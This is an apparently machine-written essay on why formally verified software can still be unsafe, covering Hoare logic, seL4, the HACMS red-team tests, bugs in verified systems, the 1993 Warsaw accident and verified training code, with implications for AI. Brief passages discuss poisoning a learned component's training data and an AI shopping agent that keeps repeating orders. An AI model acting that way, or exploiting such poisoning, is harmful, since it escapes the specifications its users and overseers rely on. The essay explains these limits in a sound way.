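# Why formally verified software can still be unsafe, and what this means for AI

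## What does a proof that a program is correct establish?

Formal verification means proving mathematically, with a machine checking the proof, that a program meets its specification in every case the specification covers. A specification is a precise statement of what the program must or must not do. So far, engineers have used formal verification mainly on software that many other programs depend on, such as operating-system kernels, compilers and cryptographic code.

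The usual alternative to proof is testing, which means running the program on some inputs and checking the outputs. A program that adds two 64-bit numbers has 2^128 possible pairs of inputs, far too many to try, and any untested pair could trigger a bug. A proof covers every pair, so it gives a much stronger guarantee. But it establishes only that one text, the program, satisfies another, the specification. People easily hear "proved correct" as "safe to run", though whether running the program would hurt anyone also depends on much besides those two texts.

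### The form of the claim

The standard way of stating what such a proof establishes goes back to 1969, when Hoare, in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, introduced a notation that ties a program to a condition on its input and a condition on its result. In today's usual lettering:

$$\{P\}\; C\; \{Q\}$$

If condition P holds before the program C starts, and C runs to its end, then condition Q holds when it stops. P is the precondition and Q the postcondition. (Hoare's own letters were P{Q}R, with Q for the program, which confuses everyone who goes back to the original.)

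Hoare's worked example is a program that divides x by y by repeated subtraction. It sets a remainder r to x and a quotient q to 0. Then, as long as y is no bigger than r, it subtracts y from r and adds 1 to q. The postcondition is that x = r + y × q and that r is smaller than y. A few lines of algebra prove this for infinitely many inputs, with no trial runs. The equation holds at the start because x = x + y × 0. Each pass through the loop preserves it because (r − y) + y × (q + 1) equals r + y × q. So the equation holds after any number of passes, and the loop can stop only once r is smaller than y.

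But if y is 0, the program subtracts 0 from r forever and never stops. The theorem is still true, because it covers only runs that end. Hoare pointed out that these rules give no basis for proving that a program terminates, and described the division theorem as a necessary but not sufficient condition for correctness. Computer scientists now call this guarantee partial correctness, and use total correctness for the stronger guarantee that the program also stops.

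The proof gives no guarantee for inputs that don't satisfy the precondition P, and if no input satisfies P, the claim holds for any Q. *The proof is in the spec* (Tolmach and Klaus, 2026), an essay from the formal-methods company Runtime Verification, lists hypotheses that nothing satisfies among the ways a theorem can be true but useless.

Proofs about real programs are long and dull, so people make mistakes in them. To catch these mistakes, they write their programs, specifications and proofs in a proof assistant, which is software that checks the proofs. Well-known proof assistants include Lean, Isabelle/HOL and Rocq (formerly called Coq). Yao (2026) explains in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search* that each proof assistant has a small logical kernel that mechanically checks every step. If the kernel is sound, it doesn't matter whether a professor, a student or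 a language model wrote the proof.

### A sorting program

Suppose someone wants a program that sorts lists. A natural first specification is that the output is in order, meaning that no item is greater than the one after it. The precondition is empty because the program should accept any list.

A program that ignores its input and always returns an empty list meets the specification, because an empty list contains no two items out of order. A proof assistant will accept a very short proof of this. The proof is valid, but the person who wrote the specification left out the requirement, too obvious to mention, that the output should contain whatever was in the input.

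So the specification needs a second clause, and the clause needs some care. "Every item in the input is in the output, and the other way round" still lets a program turn [3, 1, 3] into [1, 3]. The clause has to count: each item occurs in the output exactly as many times as in the input. For every list L and every item x,

$$\text{sort}(L)\ \text{is in order} \quad\text{and}\quad \text{count}(x, \text{sort}(L)) = \text{count}(x, L).$$

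Any program that always stops and meets both clauses must sort. Insertion sort is one such program. Given an empty list, it returns the empty list. Given a longer one, it sets the first item aside, sorts the rest, and inserts that item into the result just before the first item that is at least as large, or at the end if there is none.

The proof is by induction on the length of the list. The empty list satisfies both clauses. Suppose the program handles every list of n items correctly. Given a list of n + 1 items, it sorts all but the first, and by assumption these n items come back in order with nothing lost or added. It then inserts the first item after every smaller item and before the rest, so the list stays in order and the count for that item goes up by exactly one. The program is therefore correct for n + 1 items, and so for every length. It also stops, because each call works on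 a shorter list.

The proof assumes only that the program can tell which of any two items comes first, or that they tie. A proof assistant lets its user state and prove the theorem once, for items of any kind that allow such a comparison. The same proof therefore applies whether the program sorts library books by title or targets for an attack by expected casualties. Someone reading the proof could not tell which list the program was going to sort.

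The specification is complete as a specification of sorting. A third clause forbidding lists of targets would have to define what makes a string of text a target. But the same street address can appear in a delivery round and in a plan for a bombing, and the two differ in what people do with the list afterwards.

### Meeting the specification and having the right one

Engineers distinguish verification, which checks whether a program matches its specification, from validation, which checks whether a program that meets the specification would do what people need. The empty-list program passes verification against the one-clause specification, but that specification should have failed validation. A proof assistant only does verification.

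Validation can fail even when the specification is two lines long and the subject is pure mathematics. Fermat's Last Theorem is the statement that no positive whole numbers satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ when n is 3 or more. Xena's *…and the proof is checked in Lean* (2026), a post on a blog for mathematicians who use Lean, gives a short Lean version of that statement. Lean accepts it as well formed, but it is false, because Lean's natural numbers include 0 and 0³ + 0³ = 0³. A mathematician who knows Lean would spot the slip, but longer statements are harder to read. When the post appeared, one Lean statement of the Hodge conjecture, a famous open problem, rested on more than 10,000 lines of code beyond the standard library.

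Software often has no textbook statement to compare the formal one against. Tolmach and Klaus write that "a valid proof of the wrong property is still the wrong result," and give the example of a queue that several processes use at once. Before anyone proves anything about the queue, someone has to decide which property matters, such as that items leave in the order they arrived or that no process corrupts memory. They also have to decide whether a request for memory can fail.

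Even successful validation doesn't show that a program is safe. For Hoare, the most important property of a program was whether it accomplishes the intentions of its user, and the attacker with the list of targets is a user. The attacker's specification correctly describes what they want and the program meets it, so validation and verification both succeed.

### What a proof takes for granted

Almost every discussion of formally verified software mentions seL4 and CompCert. The first is a kernel, the part of an operating system that controls the hardware and isolates running programs from each other. The second is a compiler, which translates programs from the language C into machine instructions. *Machine-Generated Code Deserves Machine-Checked Proofs* (2026) counts CompCert among the first major successes in verifying software on a large scale. CompCert's central theorem is, roughly, that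 the translated program behaves as the original did, even if the original is a computer virus.

The main theorem about the seL4 kernel is functional correctness, which means that the C code behaves as its specification requires for every input. *What the Proof Implies*, a page by the kernel's developers, lists whole classes of error that the proof excludes. One is the buffer overflow, a flaw that attackers commonly exploit, in which a program writes past the end of a block of memory.

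All of this depends on the proof's trusted base, which is everything that must be right for the proof to hold of the running system but that nobody has proved. It includes the specification, the hardware and the proof checker. Lean, for example, has had a soundness bug, according to Xena, and this kind of fault can let a checker accept a false theorem. For seL4, *What the Proofs Assume* also lists about 340 lines of hand-written assembly code (on ARM processors) and some 1,200 lines of kernel start-up code.

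An environment assumption is a condition outside the program that a proof takes for granted. The seL4 proofs, for instance, assume that nobody has tampered with the hardware and that no device with direct access to memory overwrites the kernel. The proofs' guarantee no longer applies if a cosmic ray flips a bit in memory.

The seL4 developers reasonably argue that a list like this is a strength, because someone who wants to trust the kernel can closely examine a few small pieces instead of many thousands of lines. They also accept that the proof will always rest on some assumptions about the physical world, which people have to check by other means. Heiser (2009), in slides for a talk on seL4, showed a chain from expectation to specification to code, with the proof connecting only the specification and the code. The slides list "secure" under "not implied", with the note "define secure".

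### What "safety property" means

Formal methods uses the word "safety" in a technical sense, which makes the gap easy to miss. This sense comes from Lamport (1977). *Proving the Correctness of Multiprocess Programs* divides what one might prove about programs that run several processes at once into safety properties, which state that something will not happen, and liveness properties, which state that something must happen. In the paper's first example, a producer puts messages into a buffer with room for b of them, and a consumer takes them out. The safety property is that the number of messages in the buffer always stays between 0 and b.

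Alpern and Schneider (1985), in *Defining Liveness*, set out the now-standard formal version. They treat a run of a program as an infinite sequence of states, σ, and a property as a set P of runs. P is a safety property if every run outside it has a point of no return, that is, a finite beginning that no continuation can rescue:

$$\sigma \notin P \;\Rightarrow\; \exists i\;\forall \beta:\; \sigma_i\beta \notin P$$

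Here σᵢ is the first i states of the run, and β is any continuation from there. The "bad thing" happens at the point after which no continuation can make the run satisfy the property.

Alpern and Schneider note that their definition of safety requires only that the "bad thing" be discrete, so that one can point to the moment it occurs. Whoever writes the specification chooses what counts as bad. In one of their examples, first-come-first-served, the bad thing is serving a request ahead of an earlier one. In another, partial correctness, it is stopping with a wrong answer. They thought it naive to hope for a proof that a formal definition of safety is correct, since "good things" and "bad things" are not well-defined concepts.

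Software can therefore satisfy a safety property and still do harm. For example, if a program fires missiles at a list of coordinates, "it never fires at a point that is not on the list" is a safety property in Lamport's sense. Proving it might spare people nearby, but would also show that the program fires only at the attacker's chosen targets.

Safety properties are often easy to satisfy with a useless system. The newsletter Computer Things observes that a system that does nothing satisfies all of them. A sorting program that loops forever never returns a wrong list, so it meets both clauses of the sorting specification in the partial sense.

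A recent proof about a whole operating system has both features. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* (Kaashoek and Zeldovich, 2026) verifies xv6, a small Unix-like system, and a handful of its programs. According to its main theorem, if the user types a command to print "hello world", the only text that can appear is "hello world" or one of a list of error messages. Kaashoek and Zeldovich note that this is a safety property, which does not require the system to print anything, and they ran the system to check that it does. The theorem also covers a user who starts an unverified program inside a sandbox, a restricted space meant to contain it. In that case, the theorem guarantees that the kernel stays intact but does not constrain the text on the screen until the machine next powers off. It would still hold if the program printed the recipe for a nerve agent.

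Hoare listed the possible consequences of programming errors as "a lost spacecraft, a collapsed building, a crashed aeroplane, or a world war". A proof can rule out such errors, but people also destroy buildings deliberately, and they can do so while all the software works as specified.

### The falling cost of proofs

For decades the main obstacle to proving programs correct was the work required. *AI Could Make Formal Verification Economically Viable at Scale* (2025), a summary of an essay by the computer scientist Martin Kleppmann, reports that verifying seL4's 8,700 lines of C took 20 person-years and 200,000 lines of proof. CompCert's proofs are eight times as long as the compiler itself, according to Dafny's *The Cost of Bugs and of Verification* (2025).

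AI has sharply reduced the work needed to produce such proofs. Kleppmann (2025) explained in *Prediction* that proofs suit language models well because the checker rejects any invalid proof and the model has to try again. AI agents wrote most of the xv6 proof, which covers 6,657 lines of code and took Kaashoek and Zeldovich 102 days. This isn't directly comparable with seL4 because the theorems differ. The two researchers also planned the work in detail and were heavily involved in designing the intermediate specifications.

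Smaller jobs now cost very little. In *Solving VeriContest with a Lean-Backed Rust Verifier* (2026), agents proved every theorem in a public benchmark of verification problems, at a median of three minutes and about a dollar each. For cryptographic code, *Scaling Verification of Cryptographic Software with Aeneas, Rust, and Lean* (2026) estimates a cost of a few dollars per line. Anthropic's *LLMs are making formal software verification feasible at a much larger scale* (2026) reports that the company's model Claude proved security properties of the compiled code of 123 open-source libraries. EconoTimes' *Anthropic Details Claude's No-Crash Proofs for 239 Fuzz-Test Entry Points* (2026) explains that those guarantees apply only to particular entry points in each library, to inputs under 64 megabytes, and to a mathematical model of the processor and operating system.

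Making proofs easier to produce doesn't make it easier to choose a specification, which Tolmach and Klaus think has already become the bottleneck. Whether AI can also be trusted to write specifications is a separate problem, discussed later.

### The parts of an AI system

An AI system is also software, but people write only part of it. That part includes the training code, which adjusts a model's parameters (the numbers inside it) to reduce a measured error on data. For a language model, the first and largest stage of training uses huge amounts of text, and the error measures how badly the model predicts each next word or piece of a word. The part of the training code called the optimizer determines how the parameters change at each step. The simplest kind changes each parameter slightly in the direction that lowers the error.

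The trained model is the network that training code produces. Its behaviour comes from numbers learned in training, not written instructions, so no line of code makes it answer a question in a particular way. A capability is something a model can do when asked or given the chance, whether or not anyone intended it. An agent is a model that runs in a loop with tools, such as web search or a command line, so that its outputs become actions.

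## What harm does verification prevent, and what harm does it leave?

Most evidence about what verification prevents comes from conventional software, where verification has been most clearly successful against hackers. Proofs like seL4's rule out many of the programming mistakes that let hackers in.

### Attacking a verified helicopter

DARPA, the US military's research agency, tested this in a programme called High-Assurance Cyber Military Systems (HACMS), which aimed to build vehicles that nobody could take over remotely. The researchers worked on vehicles in pairs, one open-source and one restricted (Fisher, Launchbury and Richards, *The HACMS program*, 2017). The two aircraft were a small quadcopter and Boeing's Unmanned Little Bird, a helicopter that can fly itself or carry up to two pilots.

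The attackers, known as the Red Team, were professional penetration testers. They had no physical access to the vehicles, but they had all the source code and design documents, and six weeks to use them. They found serious vulnerabilities in every one of the original vehicles. They connected to the quadcopter in mid-flight, told it to ignore its operator, crashed the operator's computer and then flew the quadcopter themselves.

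The researchers then rewrote about 80,000 of the 100,000 lines of the quadcopter's software, according to *HACMS*, a case study on DARPA's website. They proved that the new software was memory safe, which rules out buffer overflows and similar errors, and that it dropped any message that was malformed or lacked valid credentials. They also proved that the motor controller would eventually act on every valid message that reached the quadcopter. The Red Team spent another six weeks trying to break in, but failed.

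The second round was a harder test. Manufacturers can rarely replace all the software on a vehicle, so the researchers included an unverified part, a camera application running on Linux. They used the seL4 kernel to separate it from the critical code on the same computer. Then they gave the Red Team administrator access to the Linux side, about the best starting position an attacker could hope for. During one flight, the Red Team wrecked the camera application, but the quadcopter flew on normally. The Red Team couldn't break out of the Linux partition on the Little Bird helicopter either, and DARPA reports that they failed again while the helicopter was flying with two test pilots aboard.

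The quadcopter result is impressive, but it doesn't isolate what the proofs contributed. The original quadcopter had no security, so even an unverified credential check would have made the first hijacking harder. The researchers also changed the programming language and the architecture.

DARPA's case study adds that nobody has hacked the system to this day. The Red Team's final report, Draper Laboratory's *The Fracture Project* (2017), credits the builders with "an unprecedented level of security against many important classes of attack", but also reports remaining vulnerabilities. The Red Team got one aircraft to violate its geofence, the software boundary meant to keep it inside a permitted area. They also found a way to make a ground vehicle crash into obstacles, because its designers had poorly modelled how fast it could slow down. Draper attributed both problems to specifications that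 didn't match what people intuitively wanted. Other weaknesses were in communications security, much of which the programme had excluded from its scope early on.

None of the proofs covered what a legitimate operator might order. The theorem about valid messages guarantees that the quadcopter obeys whoever holds the credentials. The Little Bird stood in for a helicopter that US special forces use, and the HACMS researchers also studied how to apply their methods to networked weapon systems. Securing a weapon this way makes it much harder to hijack, but it remains just as dangerous to the people its owner targets.

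### Why nobody has to list the attacks

In *Subversion-Resistance for Free from Formal Verification* (2026), the MIT computer scientist Adam Chlipala argues that a specification doesn't need a separate clause for each kind of attack that hackers have invented or will invent. One existing kind is return-oriented programming, in which the attacker combines fragments of a program's own code to make it do something new.

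A system that provably meets its specification can't have a hole that lets attackers run any code they like, as long as the specification forbids at least one behaviour that an attacker could program. An attacker could use such a hole to run a program that produces the forbidden behaviour. But the proof covers every possible run, including runs on the attacker's input, so the system never produces that behaviour.

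The same argument takes one line in symbols. Let R be everything the system can do over all inputs, S everything the specification allows, and A everything the attacker could program. The proof establishes that R is contained in S, and a hole would mean that A is contained in R:

$$A \subseteq R \subseteq S, \quad\text{but}\quad \text{BAD} \in A \ \text{and}\ \text{BAD} \notin S,$$

which is a contradiction.

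Chlipala gives the example of an internet service that adds positive numbers. Suppose its specification requires only that every output be positive, and doesn't mention security. An attacker who could run arbitrary code could make the service return zero, so proving that the service meets even this weak specification rules out such an attack.

The argument is sound, but it rules out only attacks that would let the attacker break the specification. A service that answers 7 to every request also meets the weak specification, and so does one that lets an attacker replace any sum with another positive number. To exclude these, the specification must require the correct sums. Chlipala extends the argument to attackers who overwrite stored data or tamper with sensor readings, reasoning that corrupting data that matter will presumably lead to a violation. This is plausible if the specification is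 strict, but much less so if it is loose.

The other limitation is that R contains only what the system can do according to the proof's model. If the attack comes through something in the trusted base, such as faulty hardware, the real system can do things that are not in R, and the contradiction no longer follows.

Chlipala also acknowledges limits to the argument. He expects people to give superintelligent systems such wide latitude to make plans and transform the world that no concise specification could cover what they do. If an attacker poisons a learned component's training data, the argument helps only when that component is an implementation detail inside a system whose specification doesn't mention it. Chlipala notes that much current AI development instead relies on the learned component to meet the specification, and that nobody can prove in advance that it won't behave unexpectedly.

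In one example, an AI shopping agent has a bug that makes it keep repeating its last order. A specification that allows only orders the user has approved would rule out that bug, as would a spending limit. But the agent could still buy bomb ingredients if its user approved the order.

### Where the bugs turn up

Chlipala's argument depends on the proof holding for the system that people actually run. In *An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems*, Fonseca, Zhang and colleagues (2017) checked how far this was true of three research prototypes, IronFleet, Verdi and Chapar. A distributed system runs on several machines that have to stay consistent with one another even when some crash or messages are lost, and the protocols for this are notoriously hard to get right.

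"An Empirical Study on the Correctness of Formally Verified Distributed Systems" reports 16 bugs. Eleven were in the interface layer that connects the verified code to the network and the disk, three were in the verification tools, and two were in specifications. More than eight months of searching found none in the protocols themselves, while one year of bug reports for four widely used unverified systems contained 12 protocol bugs. The unverified systems are much larger and have many more users, so the two counts aren't directly comparable, but the proofs do seem to have prevented bugs in the part they covered.

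Nine of the eleven interface bugs could make servers crash or hang. In Verdi, a client could put a line break inside a request, and the server would treat what followed as a separate command. The flaw that allowed this injection attack was in the unverified code that packed and unpacked messages. Another Verdi bug crashed the server when one machine had fallen more than 500,000 requests behind, because code generated from a verified function ran out of a kind of memory that the proof didn't model.

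One of the specification bugs could cause harm without an attacker. IronFleet's servers recognised duplicate requests so that a repeated message didn't take effect twice. When Fonseca and colleagues disabled this feature by changing seven lines, the program still passed verification, because the specification didn't require the feature. IronFleet's developers replied that they knew about the omission and didn't consider it a bug, since the property they had set out to prove didn't cover duplicate requests. A bank that built its payment system on IronFleet might have assumed that the proof ruled out processing the same payment request twice.

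The worst of the tool bugs was in IronFleet's build program, which could report that everything had passed if the prover crashed, even when the program being verified asserted something false. Tool bugs still occur. Trail of Bits' *A “proof” of Fermat’s Last Theorem that fits the margin* (2026) shows that Lean 4.33.1 displayed a bogus proof of the theorem as checked.

Yang, Chen and colleagues (2011) had earlier found much the same pattern in compilers. For *Finding and Understanding Bugs in C Compilers*, they built Csmith, a tool that writes random C programs, each with exactly one correct result. They compiled each program with several compilers and compared the outputs. If one compiler's output differed from the rest, that compiler was probably wrong. Over three years they reported more than 325 bugs, and every compiler they tested produced wrong code at some point without any warning.

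Csmith also found wrong-code bugs in CompCert, the verified compiler. Six came from its front end, which was still unverified. Two more came from its mathematical model of the PowerPC processor, which left out a limit on the size of a number inside an instruction. But Csmith found none in the verified middle of the compiler, where the other compilers had many of their bugs. After the front-end bugs were reported, CompCert's main developer extended the proofs to cover more of the front end. Csmith then found no wrong-code bugs in the development version in about six CPU-years of testing.

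AI agents now write verified software. Ten agents built and verified lean-zip, a Lean version of the widely used compression library zlib. *Lean proved this program was correct; then I found a bug* (2026) describes an April 2026 test in which a programmer had Claude attack the program. Claude ran it more than 105 million times on deliberately awkward inputs and found no memory errors in the verified code. But it also found that a malformed archive could crash the program, because the part that reads archive headers had no proofs.

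It also found a buffer overflow in Lean's runtime, the supporting code that every compiled Lean program relies on. A 156-byte file could be labelled as containing 2^64 − 1 bytes of data. The runtime added 24 bytes for bookkeeping, which took the total past the largest 64-bit number, so it wrapped round to 23. The runtime then reserved 23 bytes and would try to read far more data into them. An attacker might be able to exploit a bug like this, and no theorem about lean-zip could exclude it, because every such theorem assumes that the runtime works.

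One of lean-zip's main theorems states that compressing any data under a gigabyte and then decompressing it gives back the original. A program that compresses nothing would also meet this requirement, just as a useless program can meet the one-clause sorting specification.

Users can find it hard to tell which code is verified. In *Verification Theatre*, Kobeissi (2026) reports thirteen vulnerabilities in libcrux and hpke-rs, two cryptographic libraries with a reputation for being verified. Nine were in unverified code, and one of these caused real decryption failures in the messaging app Signal. The developer, Cryspen, replied that nobody had found a bug in the verified code. Kobeissi's firm, Symbolic Software, disputes this in *We Found Bugs in CE Labs’ Verified Code* (2026). In its statement, *The strengths and limits of formal verification*, Cryspen acknowledges that parts of libcrux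 have no proofs yet and lists the compilers and system libraries that users have to trust.

Engineers can fix most of these failures by verifying the header parser or the interface layer as well. More verification doesn't help when the software meets its specification and people still get hurt.

### Accidents without a bug

On 14 September 1993, a Lufthansa Airbus A320 with 70 people aboard was landing at Warsaw in heavy rain. Air traffic control had warned of wind shear, a sudden change in the wind. The pilots followed the usual advice, flying about 20 knots faster than normal and banking slightly into the crosswind they expected. But the wind had shifted behind them. The plane touched down fast and late, about 770 metres along a 2,800-metre runway, on only its right main wheels.

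After landing, an A320 slows down with its wheel brakes, its thrust reversers, which redirect the engines' thrust forwards, and its ground spoilers, panels on the wings that destroy lift and press the plane onto its wheels. Reversers and spoilers can be deadly in flight. In 1991 a reverser deployed on a Lauda Air Boeing 767 as it climbed over Thailand, and all 223 people aboard died. So the A320's computers kept both systems locked until the sensors indicated that the plane had landed. In simplified form, the rule was:

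$$\text{reversers allowed} \iff \text{load}_{\text{left}} \geq 6.3\,\text{t} \ \text{and}\ \text{load}_{\text{right}} \geq 6.3\,\text{t}$$

$$\text{spoilers allowed} \iff \text{reversers allowed} \ \text{or}\ \text{wheel speed} > 72\,\text{knots}$$

For about nine seconds neither condition held. The left wheels were still in the air, and the right wheels were skidding over a film of water instead of spinning up to speed. The pilots could not override the computers. The spoilers and reversers deployed only when the left wheels came down, about 1,525 metres along the runway and more than halfway to its end. The plane ran off the end at roughly 72 knots, hit an earth bank and caught fire. One of the pilots and a passenger died.

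The software did what its designers had specified. "The reversers never deploy in flight" is a safety property in the technical sense, and the plane satisfied it from take-off to the final impact. Checking the rule with a proof assistant would not have revealed a problem. The designers wanted to know whether the plane was on the ground, but the computers could only measure load and wheel speed. On almost every other landing, those measurements correctly indicated that it was. Airbus later reduced the required load to about 2 tonnes, which lets the plane brake sooner after a lopsided landing but leaves less margin against a false reading in the air.

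The Polish investigators put most of the blame on the crew's decisions and treated the design of the braking systems as a contributing factor. In *Analysing the 1993 Warsaw Accident with a WB-Graph*, Höhl and Ladkin (1997) concluded that the official report's list of causes left out some that its own text described, including the earth bank the plane hit after overrunning the runway. Without the bank, the plane would still have overrun the runway, but it wouldn't have hit anything there. A specification of the braking software would not have mentioned the bank.

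Robyn Lutz (1993), in *Analyzing Software Requirements Errors in Safety-Critical, Embedded Systems*, studied 387 software errors that engineers found while testing two NASA spacecraft, Voyager and Galileo. The errors that could have endangered the spacecraft came mostly from gaps between the written requirements and what the spacecraft needed to work, and from misunderstandings about how the software interacted with the rest of the system. Simple coding slips played a small part, partly because earlier tests of individual modules would already have caught many of them. Of the errors that remained, a proof that the software met its written requirements would have missed those that came from the requirements themselves.

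Nancy Leveson, an engineer at MIT, has built a general theory of accidents around cases like these. In *Engineering a Safer World* (2011) she describes an accident at a chemical plant where a computer controlled the catalyst going into a reactor and the water that cooled it. The programmers had instructions to make the computer sound an alarm and leave all the controls as they were if anything went wrong in the plant. When a sensor reported low oil in a gearbox, the computer had just added the catalyst but had not yet turned up the cooling water. It sounded the alarm and froze the controls, and the reactor overheated and vented its contents into the air.

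Every component in this story worked. Leveson concludes that safety is a property of the whole system, including the machinery, the operators and the company that sets their procedures, and that it makes little sense to ask whether software is safe on its own. The same instruction to freeze the controls might be harmless in a bottling plant. She also argues that making software more reliable, meaning that it follows its requirements more closely, doesn't necessarily make the system safer, because most serious accidents involving software stem from the requirements themselves.

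Engineers can extend the proof beyond the software by describing the reactor in equations and proving that, under those equations, the software never lets the reactor exceed a given temperature. This is worth doing, and it would probably have exposed the problem with the frozen controls, but the guarantee would depend on how well the equations describe the reactor. The HACMS team modeled how their ground vehicle slowed down, and the Red Team caused a crash by exploiting the difference between the model and the vehicle.

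### Proofs about models

Two philosophers argued in the 1980s that this dependence can't be avoided. Brian Cantwell Smith (1985) began *The Limits of Correctness* with a false alarm from October 1960, when an American radar station in Greenland reported a massive Soviet missile attack. The radar had detected the rising moon, which its designers hadn't thought about. Officers doubted the warning, partly because the Soviet leader, Nikita Khrushchev, was in New York.

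Smith saw this as an extreme case of what happens with every program. To write a program, people must first describe the part of the world it deals with, and any description leaves almost everything out. A correctness proof relates the program to a specification written in terms of that description. Mathematics has good tools for studying this relation, but no comparable theory of how the description relates to the world. Yet the program acts in the world, where everything the description left out is still present. Smith suggested that computer scientists replace the word "correctness" with "relative consistency", because they prove that two formal objects agree with each other.

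James Fetzer went further in *Program Verification: The Very Idea* (1988), arguing that verification could never guarantee how a program performs, even in theory. Hoare had opened his 1969 paper by claiming that all the consequences of running a program can in principle be deduced from its text. Fetzer replied that this confuses an algorithm with a program running on a computer. People can prove theorems about an algorithm because it is a logical structure. But a running program is a physical process, he argued, and people have to learn what it will do from experience, as with any other machine, because they can't deduce it from logic alone.

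The article infuriated many computer scientists. Ten of them, including Leveson, signed a letter attacking the journal for publishing it. They complained that Fetzer was refuting a claim that nobody working on verification made, since they all knew that their proofs were about models. The logician Jon Barwise (1989) replied more calmly in *Mathematical Proofs of Computer System Correctness*. He pointed out that all applied mathematics works by reasoning about a model and relying on the model to fit, and that the mistake is to treat the model as identical to the thing it represents.

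This reply seems right as far as it goes. Fetzer's argument applies just as well to an engineer who calculates the load on a bridge, and nobody concludes that bridge calculations are pointless. But the risk depends on how well the model fits, and some models fit much better than others. A model of a processor is usually very good, since the manufacturer built the processor to behave like the model, while a model of a wet runway is rougher. A proof that a program will never harm anyone would need a model of the people it might affect and of what they might do with its output, and no such model is nearly as accurate as a model of a processor.

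In 2013, Luke Muehlhauser applied the point to AI in *Mathematical Proofs Improve But Don’t Guarantee Security, Safety, and Friendliness*. He was then head of the Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), a non-profit that studies risks from advanced AI. His post begins with cryptography, where "provably secure" had become a selling point. In 1979, Michael Rabin proved that breaking his encryption system was as hard as factoring large numbers. This didn't prove the system secure, because nobody had proved that factoring is hard. Ron Rivest soon noticed that the system was much easier to break if an attacker could trick the user into decrypting a message of the attacker's choice, which the formal security requirements hadn't covered. Some published security proofs were also wrong. In 2009, researchers exposed an error in a four-page proof from 2007 by breaking the "provably secure" scheme.

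Muehlhauser argued that the same two doubts apply to any proof that an AI is "friendly", MIRI's word at the time for an AI that reliably acts in humanity's interests. The specification might leave out something people care about, and the proof might contain a mistake. Machine checking has since made the second doubt much smaller, but it hasn't reduced the first. Muehlhauser also expected friendliness to be harder to specify than security, because the specification would have to settle philosophical questions, which humans have a poor record of answering.

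He still wanted the proofs. The post sums up MIRI's message as the claim that a friendly AI might work if people prove it correct and definitely won't if they don't. The first half fits the argument well, but the post doesn't support the claim that an unproven AI would definitely fail.

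## What has been proved about code that trains neural networks?

Training code uses ordinary programming languages, so in principle people can verify it like any other software, but few have tried. Urban and Miné (2021), in *A Review of Formal Methods applied to Machine Learning*, found that most formal methods in the field check trained networks, a separate problem discussed later. They called training and data preparation "critical but often neglected".

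Training code is a good candidate for proof because its bugs are easy to miss. When the code computes the wrong numbers, the model often still learns, only less well, and noisy data or poorly chosen settings can have the same effect. Selsam, Liang and Dill (2017), in *Developing Bug-Free Machine Learning Systems With Formal Mathematics*, describe a case in Theano, a neural-network library that was then almost ten years old. One model's measured error kept growing in the middle of training. After various experiments, the developers agreed that Theano probably had a bug, but nobody had found it by the time the paper was written.

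### Certigrad

Selsam and colleagues used an early version of Lean to write Certigrad, the first machine-learning system with a machine-checked proof. The proof is about gradients. Training is meant to reduce a measured error, usually called the loss. The gradient of the loss is a list with one number per parameter, giving how fast the loss rises as that parameter increases. Nearly all training code computes gradients by backpropagation, which starts at the loss and works backwards through the calculation, applying the chain rule from calculus at each operation.

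Certigrad handles models that make random choices partway through the calculation. It represents a model as a graph g, whose nodes are operations, some of which draw random numbers. A single run therefore gives only one of many possible losses, and the programmer wants to reduce their average. The main theorem is

$$\mathbb{E}\big[\text{bprop}(g, \theta, X)\big] = \nabla_\theta\, \mathbb{E}\big[\text{cost}(g, X)\big],$$

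where θ stands for the parameters, X for the values at the nodes in one run, and 𝔼 for the average over all the random choices. On the left is the average of the gradients that the program computes. On the right is the true gradient of the average loss.

The theorem has four preconditions. The graph must be well formed; for example, no two nodes can share an identifier. The derivatives that backpropagation needs must exist for every outcome of the random choices. The averages must also exist, which is not guaranteed because some random quantities have none. Finally, the model must satisfy the conditions for swapping the order of averaging and differentiating. Selsam and colleagues wrote a program that proves all four for particular models.

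Most of these preconditions were missing from the researchers' first specification, and they added them when they couldn't complete the proof. The proof also exposed two errors in the code, both in a short, simple piece that stores intermediate results to avoid computing them twice. For convenience, the researchers had started with some axioms they knew were slightly false. They corrected these before finishing, which matters because one false axiom can make any statement provable. For example, if x/x = 1 even when x is 0, then 0 = 0 × 1 = 0 × (0/0) = 0/0 = 1.

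Certigrad's main theorem guarantees that gradients are correct on average, but it doesn't limit how far any one gradient can be from the correct value. Suppose a program tossed a coin before returning each gradient, and added a million to every number on heads and subtracted a million on tails. The theorem would still hold, but the model would learn nothing. Certigrad doesn't add noise like this to its gradients.

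The theorem is also about real numbers, which can have infinitely many digits, but Certigrad runs on floating-point numbers, which keep a fixed number of digits and round off the rest. Selsam and colleagues acknowledge that this substitution technically invalidates the specification. To make Certigrad fast, they also used Eigen, an unverified library, for its matrix calculations, which added Eigen to the trusted base.

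In a test, the verified system trained a small network to compress and reconstruct images from MNIST, a standard collection of handwritten digits. The loss fell as fast as it did in TensorFlow, Google's machine-learning library, and each pass through the data took only 7% longer. Both systems ran on two processor cores, so the test shows that verified code can be practical at that scale but provides little evidence about large models. The test also used an optimizer called Adam, which the theorem doesn't cover.

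### TorchLean

The most ambitious successor is TorchLean, a Lean library that resembles PyTorch, which many researchers use to write and train networks. George, Cruden and colleagues (2026), in *TorchLean*, prove that for a graph G with inputs x (including the parameters),

$$\text{backprop}(G, x, s) = \big(D[\![G]\!](x)\big)^{\top} s.$$

Here D⟦G⟧(x) is the table of derivatives of every output with respect to every input, and s gives a weight to each output. If the only output is the loss and s is 1, the right-hand side is the gradient of the loss. The equation holds for each run, with no averaging.

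George and colleagues prove that each operation's backward rule is correct, then use the chain rule to extend the result to any graph built from those operations. For example, suppose the loss is w² + 3w and w is 2. The parameter w affects the loss through both terms, so backpropagation adds 2w = 4 from the first term to 3 from the second and gets 7, the derivative of the whole expression. If a program kept only the last contribution, it would return 3 and the proof would fail.

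Some operations have no derivative at certain points. ReLU, a very common one, replaces negative numbers with 0 and leaves positive numbers alone, so its graph has a corner at 0. The theorem covers ReLU only when its input isn't 0. At 0, TorchLean uses a fixed convention for the derivative, as other libraries do.

TorchLean can run small GPT-style models, and the gradient theorem covers many of their parts, including attention, the operation that determines how much each word draws on the others. But George and colleagues list full GPT models as not covered, along with blocks that use a causal mask, which hides later words from a model that is learning to predict the next one. If a bug lets those words through, the model can copy the answers and achieve a very low loss while learning little of use. TorchLean makes the mask part of the definition of attention, so programmers can at least state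 the requirement precisely.

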